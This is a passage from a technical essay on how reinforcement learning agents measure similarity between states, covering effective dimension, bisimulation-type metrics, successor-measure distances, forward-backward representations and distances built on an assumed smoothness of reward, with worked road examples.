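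How much each observation helps depends on a quantity called the effective dimension of the features. For each state, a weighted sum of the features can reproduce some share of the spike function that is 1 at that state and 0 everywhere else. The effective dimension is the largest such share over all states, times the number of states. If the features can reproduce a state's spike perfectly, what the agent learns about other states does not constrain its value estimate for that state.

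Giving every state its own feature is the counterpart of the discrete metric. These features can represent any value function, so they introduce no error of their own, but the effective dimension equals the number of states, and the number of observations needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to it. A single feature that is the same in every state is the counterpart of the trivial metric. Its effective dimension is 1, and every observation helps everywhere, but the only functions it can represent are constants. For 200 states and 95 percent confidence, the theorem that bounds the agent's error applies from about 16,000 observations with separate features and from 39 with the single one. (Such bounds are cautious, and an agent may well need fewer.)

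Le Lan, Tu and colleagues also found that effective dimension was related to how well existing agents performed on Atari games. Adding a training objective based on effective dimension gave promising gains for agents that learn from recorded play.

### Learned distances since then

Researchers can't compute these distances exactly in larger worlds, so they train encoders to approximate them. Bisimulation is still a common target, and *PAMD* (2026), a method for agents that take camera images as input, builds on it. The most thorough comparison is *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which tested five methods that learn bisimulation-type distances and two that learn no distance. The tests covered 34 simulated control tasks with many kinds of distracting noise, 370 combinations in all.

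Besides the agents' scores, they measured how well each encoder ignored the noise. They computed the average distance between two observations of the same underlying state with different noise, and the average distance between two random observations. Their "denoising factor" is the second average minus the first, divided by the sum of the two. A perfect encoder scores 1. The discrete metric would score 0 if no two noisy observations were identical, because both averages would be 1.

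The learned distances contributed less than earlier papers had suggested. DeepMDP, one of the two methods without a distance, trains its encoder to predict the next reward and its own next output. With layer normalization, a standard rescaling of the encoder's output, DeepMDP did about as well as SimSR, the best distance-based method on tasks without camera input. On a hard version of a task where a robot finger turns an object, the rescaling raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000, and SimSR's from 885 to 917. Much of SimSR's success came from predicting its own next output, as DeepMDP does. DBC, the method whose collapse Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong studied, consistently came last.

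Luo and colleagues then trained separate encoders on one objective at a time, using data that a standard agent collected. Encoders trained only to match a distance removed some noise. Encoders trained only to predict their own next output removed more, and adding the distance objective generally brought no further improvement. Adding reward prediction helped only a little. In these tasks, then, the encoders could learn which observations to treat as the same mostly from an objective that uses no reward. This worked because Luo and colleagues had designed the noise to change on its own and never affect the reward. Ignoring the noise therefore excluded only value functions that depend on it, which none of the tasks could have.

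## One distance that serves every bounded reward

An agent that has to recompute its distances for every new reward gains little from having them. Suppose instead that the designer of a distance knows only which rewards are possible. For each pair of states, the designer can take the difference in value under every reward in this family and keep the largest:

d(s, t) = max over rewards r in the family of |Vᵣ(s) − Vᵣ(t)|,

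where Vᵣ is the value function under reward r. This distance obeys the triangle inequality because each of the differences does. It meets the guarantee with K = 1 for the whole family at once. No smaller distance can do so, because shrinking the distance between any two states would break the guarantee for the reward that produced their maximum.

If the family contains only reward 1, this distance is the value difference from the previous section. Adding reward 2 increases E's distance from W from 0 to 1, and its distance from C and L from 9 to 10. Distances grow as the family covers more rewards, but even a family containing every reward of limited size doesn't put all states equally far apart.

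Research on "zero-shot" reinforcement learning, where an agent must act well on a reward it learns of only after training, starts from a family of MDPs that share everything except the reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines such a family, in which the reward may come from the set of all possible rewards or from a narrower set of tasks. The family in this section has one MDP for every reward function that gives each state a reward between −1 and 1.

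### Counting visits

There are infinitely many such rewards, but for a fixed policy one table covers them all. The successor measure gives, for each starting state, the expected discounted number of visits to every state, where a later visit counts for less, just as a later reward does. *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017) credits the idea to a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan. On the roads, with γ = 0.9, the table is:

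| Start | Visits to H | to E | to W | to C | to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, with one row for each present state and one column for each next state. The table is then M = I + γP + γ²P² + …, where I is the identity matrix. If we multiply this series by I − γP, every term after the first cancels, so M = (I − γP)⁻¹. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, describe M as the object that turns any reward function into its value function: V = Mr, with the rewards written as a column r. The entry for s and x is also the value of s under a reward that pays 1 in x and nothing elsewhere. (In large worlds, researchers learn a compressed version of M, as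 in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*.)

So the difference in value between s and t is the sum, over all states x, of (M(s, x) − M(t, x)) · r(x). To make it as large as possible, let the reward be 1 in every state that the agent visits more from s than from t, and −1 in every state that it visits less. Each term then contributes its absolute size, and the maximum is

d(s, t) = Σₓ |M(s, x) − M(t, x)|.

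This is the L1 distance between the two rows of M. It is the smallest distance that bounds the difference in value between the two states for every reward between −1 and 1. Computing it requires only the transitions, the policy and γ.

On the roads, E and W differ by one visit to E and one visit to W, so they are 2 apart. E and H are also 2 apart, since starting from E replaces one visit to H with one visit to E. C and L are 2 apart for the same reason. Any two states from different groups are 20 apart. For example, the agent makes a total of ten discounted visits to E and H if it starts from E, and ten to C and L if it starts from C, with no state in common. This is the largest possible distance here, because each row of M adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

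Chance produces distances in between. The muddy road, which leads home four times in five, is 5.6 from E and 16.4 from C.

*Eigenoption Discovery* treats the successor measure as a similarity "in terms of time". Its example is a map with walls, where a state that looks close but takes a long detour to reach counts as less similar than one that is farther away on the map but quicker to reach. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formula for states on a one-way road, using total variation, which is half the L1 distance. In L1 terms, two states k steps apart are at distance 2(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this is 2 for one step, 3.8 for two and 5.42 for three, and it approaches 20 as k grows. Loops bring states closer together because the agent keeps coming back. On a loop of four states, opposite states are two steps apart, but their distance is only about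 2.1.

### No two states can merge without loss

Two different states are always at least 2/(1 + γ) apart, or about 1.05 when γ is 0.9, however much the agent moves back and forth. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking* proves this for deterministic transitions by examining paths and loops, and leaves open what determines these distances when transitions are random. A short matrix argument, worked out here, proves the lower bound for random transitions as well.

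Write M_s for the row of M that belongs to s, and e_s for a row with 1 in the place of s and 0 everywhere else. Since M(I − γP) = I,

(M_s − M_t)(I − γP) = e_s − e_t.

The absolute entries on the right add up to 2. On the left, multiplying a row by P redistributes its entries among the states, which may cancel positive and negative amounts but can't increase their total size. Multiplying by I − γP therefore increases the total size by a factor of at most 1 + γ. So 2 is at most (1 + γ) · d(s, t), which gives the bound.

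Two states, A and B, attain this bound when the agent moves from each to the other at every step. Starting from A, the discounted visits are 1/(1 − γ²) to A and γ/(1 − γ²) to B. Starting from B, these numbers are reversed. The discounted visits therefore differ by 1/(1 + γ) at each state, for a total of 2/(1 + γ). The values of A and B differ most when the reward is 1 in A and −1 in B, because an agent that starts in A then receives each reward of 1 one step earlier than an agent that starts in B.

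Merging any two states therefore loses a difference in value under some reward in the family. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking* has a stronger result about optimal value, that two different states have exactly the same optimal value with probability zero when the reward function is drawn at random from any continuous distribution. E and W tie under reward 1 only because both roads give exactly zero reward. A designer who requires separation for every bounded reward has to keep all states apart, as the discrete metric does.

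### When the agent can choose

So far the policy has been fixed, but an agent with choices will change its policy when the reward changes. For example, suppose the agent can choose at a junction J between going home and getting lost, and its current policy always goes home. Under that policy, the distance between J and E is 2. If the reward is then 1 at J and when lost, and −1 everywhere else, the best policy at J is to get lost, which gives J a value of 10, while E has a value of −10.

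For any two different states s and t, some reward still makes their optimal values differ by at least 1 − γ. Let the reward be 1 in state s and 0 in every other state. An agent in s receives 1 at once, so V*(s), the optimal value of s, is at least 1. An agent in t receives nothing until it reaches s, which takes at least one step, so V*(t) is at most γ · V*(s). The gap is therefore at least (1 − γ) · V*(s), which is at least 1 − γ.

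That is only 0.1 when γ is 0.9, but a better choice of reward recovers the earlier bound (this step, too, is worked out here). We start by assigning a value of 1/(1 + γ) to s, −1/(1 + γ) to t, and 0 to every other state. We then set each state's reward to its value minus γ times the highest average next-state value that any action gives. The assigned values are optimal for this reward, and no reward exceeds 1/(1 + γ) + γ/(1 + γ) = 1 in absolute value. The values of s and t therefore again differ by 2/(1 + γ), even when the agent acts optimally.

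For an upper limit, the designer can compute the L1 distance under every policy and take the largest. Whatever the reward, some policy is optimal for it from every state, so the difference in optimal value can't exceed this maximum. The number of policies makes this hopeless in any large world, but the formula for the bisimulation metric offers a cruder alternative. The proof of its guarantee needed a first term at least as large as the difference in reward. Rewards between −1 and 1 never differ by more than 2, so the designer can put the number 2 there for any two different states:

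d(s, t) = 2 + γ · max over a of W_d(P(s, a), P(t, a)), for s ≠ t.

This distance bounds the difference in optimal value for every reward in the family without using a reward function. It also avoids the collapse that occurred when the formula's first term was missing. On the roads it gives the same distances as the successor measure, 2 within a group and 20 across groups. But for two states that swap places, it gives 20 where the true maximum is 1.05, because it doesn't let gains and losses cancel.

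### What merging costs

In the road example, the transitions alone split the five states into the group that ends at home and the group that ends lost. The undiscounted bisimulation equation without rewards gave the same groups, but the distance between them could be any number, whereas here the bound on reward sets the scale of that distance.

If the agent learns that E is worth 9 under some reward in the family, W must be worth between 7 and 10, the most any state can be worth. The discrete metric needs K = 20 for this family, so the agent could infer nothing about W from it. An agent that gives every state in a group the value of one of them errs by at most 2, a tenth of the range of possible values (−10 to 10). With a γ of 0.99, the same states are still 2 apart, but the groups are 200 apart and the error is at most a hundredth of the range.

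This is a problem for step 4 of the argument, which denies that a reward-free distance can transfer values to a new task. Such a distance can transfer them approximately, within a known margin, to every task in the family, and the only thing the designer needs to know about the reward is its bound.

But the tenth is a fraction of the widest range of values that any reward in the family can produce, and the agent's actual reward may produce a much narrower range. If only road E gives a reward, 1 for each visit, then E is worth 1 and every other state is worth 0. Merging E with W then causes an error of 1, which is well within the margin but loses the only difference in value in the world.

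A rare but very large reward disrupts the grouping more. If the reward in state x can be as large as b(x) in either direction, the smallest distance weights each difference in visits by b(x). Suppose there may be treasure on road W, so that a visit could be worth as much as 100, while rewards in every other state stay between −1 and 1. W is then 101 from E and from H, although E is only 20 from C. The two groups disappear because the agent's single visit to W can matter more than everything that happens afterwards.

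The designer could instead raise the bound to 100 for every state. This multiplies all the original distances by 100 and restores the groups, with an error of at most a tenth of the new range. But that error can now be 200, ten times the range of values that ordinary rewards produce. To use the original distances, the designer has to know that there is no treasure, which is knowledge about value even without a reward function.

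### Ugly ducklings

The result seems to conflict with an old philosophical argument that nothing is more similar to one thing than to another until someone decides which properties matter. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved what he named the theorem of the ugly duckling. In Blumson's presentation of it, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, every pair of different things shares the same number of possible predicates. If similarity depends only on how many properties things share, and every predicate picks out a property, then an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

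The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached the same conclusion by counting sets. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020), the French translation of an essay from the early 1970s, he treats membership of a set as a property. In a world of n things, any two are both members of exactly 2ⁿ⁻² sets. In the road example n is 5, so E and W share 8 sets, and so do E and L. Quine (1969) likewise objected that defining similarity by shared properties only replaces the problem with that of deciding what should count as a property.

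Goodman considers the obvious repair of weighting properties by their importance, but finds that importance depends on context and interests. At an airport, a bystander may compare luggage by shape and colour, while the pilot compares it by weight and the owner by destination. Blumson accepts the theorem but argues that degrees of resemblance make sense if we weight properties by how natural or important they are.

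Goodman's position is close to the argument about state similarities, with interests in place of rewards, and the two can be connected exactly. Each set of road states, including the empty set, corresponds to a reward that is 1 inside the set and 0 outside it. There are 32 such rewards, and any two states receive different rewards under exactly half of them. When γ is 0, value is the same as reward, so under this collection all pairs of states are equally far apart, both on average and in the worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking* notes that at γ = 0 the visits from any two different states don't overlap, which puts every pair at distance 2. This is the discrete metric again, as Watanabe's theorem would lead one to expect.

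With γ = 0.9 and the same 32 rewards weighted equally, the values of E and W differ by 0.5 on average, and those of H (home) and L (lost) differ by 5. The second difference is larger because of the transitions, not because anyone chose to weight some properties more than others. The agent receives the reward at home repeatedly if it starts in H, E or W, and never if it starts in C or L.

Goodman could reply that the interests have entered elsewhere, in one of two possible places. The first is the choice to bound rewards rather than values. If the family contained every reward function that produces values between −10 and 10, every pair of states would be 20 apart again. But for home to be worth −10 and E worth 10, a single visit to road E would have to give a reward of 19, which the bound on rewards excludes. The distances are unequal because the designer has assumed that no single visit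 can matter that much.

The other is the list of states. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, groups the ugly duckling with another puzzle of Goodman's, about the predicate "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Watanabe attributes both puzzles to logic and language and covers them with one general theorem. Something similar can happen with the roads. Suppose a model has two permanent home states, one for an agent that arrived by E and one for an agent that arrived by W. The agent would notice no difference in how the world behaves. But a reward could now be 1 in one home and −1 in the other, so E and W, which were 2 apart, are 20 apart, as far from each other as either is from the cliff road.

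## Forward-backward representations, learned before the reward is known

The successor measure turns any reward into values, but only for one policy at a time. An agent needs the successor measure of the best policy under the new reward, but it can't identify that policy until it knows the reward. The successor measure is also a table with a row and a column for every state, which is unworkable for an agent that sees through a camera. To address both problems, Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed the forward-backward (FB) representation in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*. It stores compressed tables for a range of policies, along with a rule for choosing a policy once the reward is known.

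### How the method works

FB applies the successor measure to pairs of a state and an action, so for a given policy M(s, a, s′, a′) counts the discounted visits to the pair s′, a′ after the agent takes action a in state s. FB replaces this entry with the product of two short lists of d numbers each. The forward list F(s, a, z) describes where the agent goes after taking a in s, and the backward list B(s′, a′) describes how an agent gets to s′ and a′. Multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results (the dot product) should give the visit count, divided by the share ρ of the training data that the visited pair makes up:

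F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) = M(s, a, s′, a′) / ρ(s′, a′).

The z in this formula is also a list of d numbers. It stands for the policy that, in each state s, takes the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. The method has four steps.

1. The agent explores and records transitions: a state, an action and the next state. It records no rewards.
2. Two neural networks learn F and B from these records. For each update, the program draws a random z and nudges the networks towards consistent counts. The visits to a pair must equal γ times the visits to it from the next state, where the policy for z chooses the next action, plus 1 if the agent starts at that very pair.
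3. When the reward arrives, the agent computes z = E[r(s, a) B(s, a)], the average over the recorded data of the reward times B.
4. From then on, it takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

If the factored counts are exact, the policy for the z from step 3 is optimal for the revealed reward, and the agent finds it by computing one average, without planning. The value of an action under this policy is the sum, over all pairs, of the visits to the pair times its reward. Substituting the factored counts gives F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ r B, and the sum is z itself. So F(s, a, z) · z is the policy's true action value under the revealed reward. The policy always takes the action for which this value is highest, and a policy that is greedy with respect to its own action values is optimal.

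If the task is to reach a certain place, z is B for that place. To avoid forbidden places as well, the agent subtracts a multiple of their B from z. Touati and Ollivier show sample paths on which agents avoid forbidden areas in this way, or go to the nearer of two goals, although the agents were not trained on either task.

### How many dimensions an exact representation needs

Touati and Ollivier prove that, in a finite world, exact F and B exist if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that they don't exist for any smaller d.

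Their argument uses the rank of a table, which is the largest number of rows you can choose so that none is a weighted sum of the others. With n state-action pairs, M is an n-by-n table. It is the inverse of I − γP, so it is invertible and therefore has rank n. Dividing the columns by ρ doesn't change the rank. But the product of an n-by-d table and a d-by-n table has rank at most d, so it can equal M only if d is at least n.

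An exact representation is therefore no smaller than the table it was meant to compress. If states or actions vary continuously, n is infinite, and no network with finite lists can represent M exactly.

Zheng and colleagues show that when d is less than n, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in value. The world from their convergence experiments can illustrate this. It has a start state and two states the agent cannot leave, left and right. At the start, the agent can stay, go left or go right. With three actions in each of the three states, there are nine state-action pairs. If rewards depend only on the state, the same rank argument requires three dimensions.

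Suppose B has only two components. B is (1, 0) for the start and (0, 1) for both left and right, so it records whether the agent has settled but not where. Now let the reward be 1 per step on the left, −1 on the right and 0 at the start. If the data contain the three states equally often, the contributions of left and right cancel, and z is (0, 0). The predicted value of every action is F · z = 0, whatever F is. With γ = 0.9, going left is actually worth 9 and going right −9, but the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

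Any other two-dimensional B has a reward like this. Setting both entries of z to zero gives two equations in three unknown rewards, which always have a nonzero solution. The optimal action values for that reward can't all be zero, because the reward equals the value of an action minus the discounted value of what follows. The prediction of zero is therefore wrong somewhere. Multiplying the reward by 100 leaves the prediction at zero and raises the error of 9 to 900.

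The error can be arbitrarily large only because the last step multiplies the reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no value exceeds 10 in size, so predicting zero is never off by more than 10. The multiplication doesn't change the error relative to the reward. The more serious problem is that all actions look equally good to the agent, so it has no basis for choosing among them.

(An agent needs only the differences between actions to choose well. Touati and Ollivier describe a variant that adds to F · B a term that depends on the state and z but not on the action, and this term can have any rank. The limit of d then applies only to the differences.)

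### What a small representation keeps

A small representation handles some rewards perfectly and reduces some to zero, and all other rewards fall between these extremes. For a single policy, Touati and Ollivier note that the best fit with d dimensions is a truncated singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of simple components, each with a strength, and keeps the d strongest.

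The roads example is small enough to work through by hand. With equal amounts of data from all five states, the strengths of the five components are about 16.2, 13.5, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6. The two strongest correspond almost exactly to visits to home and to being lost. The other three contain nearly everything about the roads. The table compares the true values with those the two strongest components give, first for reward 1 and then for a reward of 1 on road E and zero elsewhere.

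| State | True value, reward 1 | Two dimensions | True value, reward on E only | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 10 | 9.98 | 0 | 0.34 |
| E | 9 | 9.01 | 1 | 0.31 |
| W | 9 | 9.01 | 0 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two dimensions, the representation gives almost perfect values for reward 1. For the reward on E, it does not distinguish E from W and gives home a higher value than both. The successor-measure distance produced the same two groups, and the compression shares its weakness. With a treasure of 100 on road W, the estimated values are 31 for W and 34 for home, but the true values are 100 and 0.

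The straight-line distance between two states' F vectors also serves as a distance between the states. For a fixed policy and an exact representation, it bounds the difference in action value between states s and t for every reward. This difference is the difference between their F vectors times the reward's z, so it can't exceed the distance between the vectors times the length of z, and K is therefore the length of z. With too few dimensions, some rewards have a z of length zero, and the supposed bound would then imply that all states are equally good. Limiting the number of dimensions has removed these rewards from the reward family, even though the limit was set without using any reward.

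Touati and Ollivier prove a bound on the value lost when B can't represent the reward exactly. If B is fixed and F is learned perfectly, the agent acts optimally for the closest approximation to the reward that a weighted sum of B's entries can give. The loss in value is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest gap between the reward and this approximation, or 20 times the gap when γ is 0.9. They expect training to first capture rewards that change little from one step to the next, and to blur fine detail, though they say they have no rigorous result for the full method. In a maze of four rooms, an agent using a 25-dimensional representation often stopped right next to its goal. With 75 dimensions, the peak in the value map was much sharper.

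### A simpler version, and how well both perform

Even with enough dimensions, training may not find the exact solution, because F determines which action each policy takes, and those actions determine the visits that F has to predict. Zheng and colleagues show that this circular dependence rules out the usual proof of convergence, which requires every round of training to shrink the difference between any two candidate solutions. If we rotate all the F and B vectors in the same way, every product F · B stays the same, but a different action may now score highest for a given z. Two candidates that agree on every visit count can therefore disagree after the next round. Whether FB converges in practice remains an open problem.

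Their alternative, one-step FB, avoids this circularity by predicting visits for one fixed policy, the one that collected the data. F no longer takes z as an input. Once the reward is known, the agent still picks the action with the highest F · z, but F · z is now the value of taking that action and then behaving as the data collector did. The resulting policy can be suboptimal. Suppose one action leads to a certain reward of 5 and the other leads to a choice between 9 and 0. If the data collector chose between 9 and 0 with equal probability, then, ignoring discounting, one-step FB values the second action at 4.5, so the agent takes the 5 even though it could have got 9.

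Zheng and colleagues trained FB and one-step FB for 100,000 steps in the three-state world, with exact visit counts as targets. The error in FB's visit ratios levelled off at about 0.04, and its policies still diverged slightly from the optimal ones. Doubling all rewards or adding a constant to them should also leave F unchanged, because neither changes which policy is best, but FB's F changed. All of one-step FB's errors fell below 0.0000001 within 40,000 steps. But its target was much easier, a single fixed table instead of a different one for every z, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable.

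Task performance is a fairer comparison. Zheng and colleagues tested both versions and five other methods in ten domains. Four domains use simulated bodies or a robot arm and have four tasks each. In the other six, which have five tasks each, the agent must reach goals in mazes or by manipulating objects, and in two of these it sees only camera images. Every method trained on recorded data without rewards, then attempted each task without further training. Zheng and colleagues programmed all the methods themselves because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. Scores are averages over eight runs (four with images), and their scale differs between domains.

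| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Robot arm (jaco) | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Large ant maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Ant maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Single cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Scene with objects | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Single cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Scene with objects, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

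One-step FB was best, or within 5 percent of the best, in five of the ten domains. On average, it scored 1.4 times as high as FB. The abstract instead reports an average improvement of 24 percent, without naming the baseline.

Most of the advantage over FB comes from the quadruped and the robot arm, where the score more than doubled. In the other eight domains the average ratio is about 1.2, and in seven of the ten the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. The experiments therefore support the modest claim that planning for one fixed policy reduces performance little on these tasks and sometimes improves it a lot. They don't test the dimension theorem, since both versions use far fewer dimensions than an exact representation would need.

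### Where assumptions about reward enter

The training data contains no rewards, but the number of dimensions in the representation, the choice of data, and the z vectors drawn in training affect which rewards the agent can later optimize.

The data matter because z is an average over recorded pairs. If the data include only trips that ended at home, the average has no term for being lost, and a penalty for being lost would not affect z. Touati and Ollivier therefore require the data to cover every part of the world the agent can reach. They also assume that the agent observes rewards on the same mix of states as in training, although they give a correction for a different mix.

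The choice of z vectors is also an assumption about reward, though a less obvious one. Each randomly drawn z amounts to a made-up reward, a particular weighted sum of B's entries, and F has to learn the policy for it. The standard practice is to draw all directions of z with equal probability. In the roads example with two dimensions, F is therefore trained on rewards for being lost as often as on rewards for being home.

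Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that this even treatment of tasks wastes most of the training. They summarize a policy by the discounted total it collects of each feature, using B as the features. The policy's return on task z is the dot product of these totals with z. If z is drawn uniformly from all vectors of length 1, the variance in return between policies, averaged over tasks, equals the total variance of the policies' feature totals divided by d. Suppose policies differ in only two directions, with a total variance of 1. The average is then 0.5 when d = 2 and 0.01 when d = 100. When d is large, nearly all policies therefore look equally good on a typical randomly drawn task, and noise in the training can hide which is better.

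Their proposition that the average goes to zero as d grows requires the total variance to stay bounded. This is less certain for FB, because its training pushes the average square of each entry of B towards 1. The combined size of the entries then grows with d, and the policies' total variance may grow too.

As a remedy, Bendib and colleagues take the tasks from the recorded data. The program picks a stretch of a recorded trajectory, adds up its discounted features and scales the sum to length 1 to get the task. Of all task vectors of length 1, this one gives the stretch its highest return. The recorded behaviour may not be the best for the task, but it shows that an agent can do something of the kind. They changed only the source of the tasks, not how the features are learned. Performance on new tasks rose by 20 percent on average across several environments, existing methods and sizes of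 d.

This replaces one assumption about reward with another, that future tasks will reward the sort of thing the recorded agents did. In the roads example with one feature for each state, the stretch E, H, H yields a task that rewards E with 1 and H with 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, before scaling. Every task made this way rewards the places the agent visited, so none contains a penalty, whereas uniform sampling produces penalties as often as rewards. Learned features can have negative entries, so tasks built from them may contain penalties. Touati and Ollivier had already suggested drawing z to match any prior information about the rewards.

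Di Ventura and colleagues call this halfway position "pseudo reward-free", meaning that a method trains on arbitrary rewards that carry no information about the later tasks. They call a method reward-free only if its training objective involves no reward at all. They classify FB as pseudo reward-free because its policies and rewards share the same z. FB is still reward-free in the sense used so far, that the similarity is built before anyone specifies a reward. Their label is a useful reminder that the designer has to choose a distribution of rewards.

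One-step FB avoids that distribution by learning F and B without made-up rewards, but they describe only one policy, so, as Di Ventura and colleagues point out, even data covering every state and action don't guarantee optimal behaviour. They also describe the Proto Successor Measure, which represents many policies without using any rewards but has to search among them when a reward is given. In a small grid world where they could compute every source of error exactly, the methods they compared had similar total error and differed mainly in where it arose. The grid world has 104 states and four actions, so an exact FB representation for rewards on state-action pairs would need 416 dimensions.

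### Whether the rewards people pose are the ones it serves

Defenders of FB can accept the theorems and reply that nobody needs all rewards. A reward that a small representation fails to capture may be an arbitrary mix of bonuses and penalties that nobody would ask for. Touati and Ollivier say that the number of dimensions required for all rewards can be far more than the tasks of interest need, and they prove that a handful is enough for reaching any single goal on certain grids.

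Their experiments give this reply some support. They compared FB with a standard algorithm trained specifically to reach goals, using two mazes, a simulated robot arm, and a version of the video game Ms. Pacman. FB's success rose with the number of dimensions, and at its best it matched the standard algorithm. In Ms. Pacman, the standard algorithm failed completely until they added a technique for learning from missed goals, and FB learned faster than even this improved version. About 100 dimensions were enough to navigate the game, despite its enormous number of possible screens.

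However, the 100 dimensions should be compared with the 148 positions used as goals in Ms. Pacman, not with the number of screens. Touati and Ollivier built B from the agent's position alone. An exact representation for rewards that depend only on position needs one dimension per position, so 100 dimensions is a reduction of about a third. They also tested tasks with forbidden areas or two goals, but they report sample paths for these, not success rates.

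The gain that Bendib and colleagues report also indirectly supports the reply. They observe that benchmark designers usually choose physically plausible variations of behaviour, such as different gaits, jumps or flips. If such tasks were no closer to the recorded behaviour than a random direction is, drawing the training tasks from the records should not have helped. But the gain also means that the usual training was worse for these tasks than it could have been.

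The results on the ten domains are harder to interpret. Moving a single cube to a goal is the kind of task that people pose, but FB scored 2 on it and one-step FB scored 3, while HILP, which learns a distance between states based on travel time, scored 30. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the sparse reward is the cause, because it is nonzero only at the goal and a single B vector therefore has to represent the whole task. Yet with camera images, FB scored 12 on the cube tasks and HILP scored 8. The reward was equally sparse with and without images, so it can't be the whole explanation.

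A designer who knows something about the coming rewards can also build that knowledge in explicitly. Touati and Ollivier did this in Ms. Pacman by making B depend only on the agent's position, while F still takes the whole screen as input, including the monsters. B then covers every reward that depends only on position, however irregular. But it can't represent a reward for eating the last dot in the maze, however many dimensions it has, because that reward also depends on which dots remain.

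## Assuming that value varies smoothly along a given distance

Instead of assuming that the coming rewards depend only on position, a designer can let them depend on any feature of a state and assume only that similar states never have very different rewards. Similarity is measured by a distance g that the designer already has from another source, such as metres on a map or the difference between two camera images.

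Putting g where the bisimulation metric has the difference in reward gives

d(s, t) = g(s, t) + γ · max over a of W_d(P(s, a), P(t, a)),

where W_d is again the cheapest way of turning one next-state distribution into the other. The formula that covered every reward between −1 and 1 is a special case, with g equal to 2 for any two different states.

For worlds without actions, this equation comes from optimal transport, where g is called the "ground cost". Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, point out that it becomes the equation for the bisimulation metric if the ground cost is the difference in reward, scaled by 1 − γ. As far as they know, nobody had published this connection before, although both fields had used their own version of the equation for years.

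### The guarantee and its proof

The reward family consists of all rewards r that satisfy |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| ≤ L · g(s, t) for every action a and every two states s and t. For each of these rewards, the optimal values of s and t differ by at most L · d(s, t).

The proof is the induction that Ferns and colleagues used for the original metric, with the factor L added. Suppose that after round n the values of any two states x and y differ by at most L · dₙ(x, y). For any action, the immediate rewards from s and t differ by at most L · g(s, t), and the averages of Vₙ over the next states differ by at most L · W, where W is computed with dₙ. The action's total values at s and t therefore differ by at most L · (g(s, t) + γW), which is at most L · dₙ₊₁(s, t), so the bound also holds after the next round and in the limit.

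If the difference in reward exceeds L · g by at most ε for some pairs of states, the same induction bounds the difference in value between s and t by L · d(s, t) + ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the added term is 10ε.

### What the choice of g does on the roads

Let g measure how different two places look. Road E and the cliff road C are nearly identical mountain roads, so g is 0.1 for them and 1 for every other pair of states. In the resulting metric, H and L are 10 apart, as they were under the original metric with reward 1. E and W lead to the same place, so they are 1 apart. E and C are 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 apart, 9 of which comes from where they lead.

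Reward 1 equals 1 at home and 0 elsewhere, so it belongs to the family with L = 1. Suppose instead that home and being lost look almost alike, with g(H, L) = 0.01. Their distance falls to 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, but reward 1 still differs by 1 between them, so the constant L must be 100. The table compares the bounds under the two versions of g.

| Pair | True difference in value, reward 1 | Bound if g(H, L) = 1 and L = 1 | Bound if g(H, L) = 0.01 and L = 100 |
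|---|---|---|---|
| E–W | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| E–H | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| E–C | 9 | 9.1 | 19 |
| H–L | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The guarantee holds in both versions, but in the second every bound is at least 10, the whole range of values under reward 1, so an agent that knows the value of one state learns nothing about any other. A designer who kept L at 1 despite seeing that home and being lost look alike would be worse off, because the bound would then put the two states' values within 0.1 of each other.

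Even with the first version of g, reward 2 requires L = 10, because it is 1 on road E and 0 on C, which are only 0.1 apart. If the designer had chosen L = 1, the bound on the difference in value between E and C would be 9.1, but their values under reward 2 are 10 and 0. Raising L to 10 makes the bound hold for E and C but makes it useless for E and W.

d is not always the smallest distance with the guarantee for this family. For a fixed policy, the smallest is the minimum transport cost of turning the discounted visits from s into the discounted visits from t, where the cost of moving a visit from x to y is g(x, y). This follows from a duality theorem that Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe as finding the most discriminating test function that the transport cost allows. Here the cost is g and the test function is the reward. On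 the roads, the two distances are equal. For two states that swap places at every step, d is again 19 times as large as it needs to be, because it doesn't let gains and losses cancel.

### Using g directly

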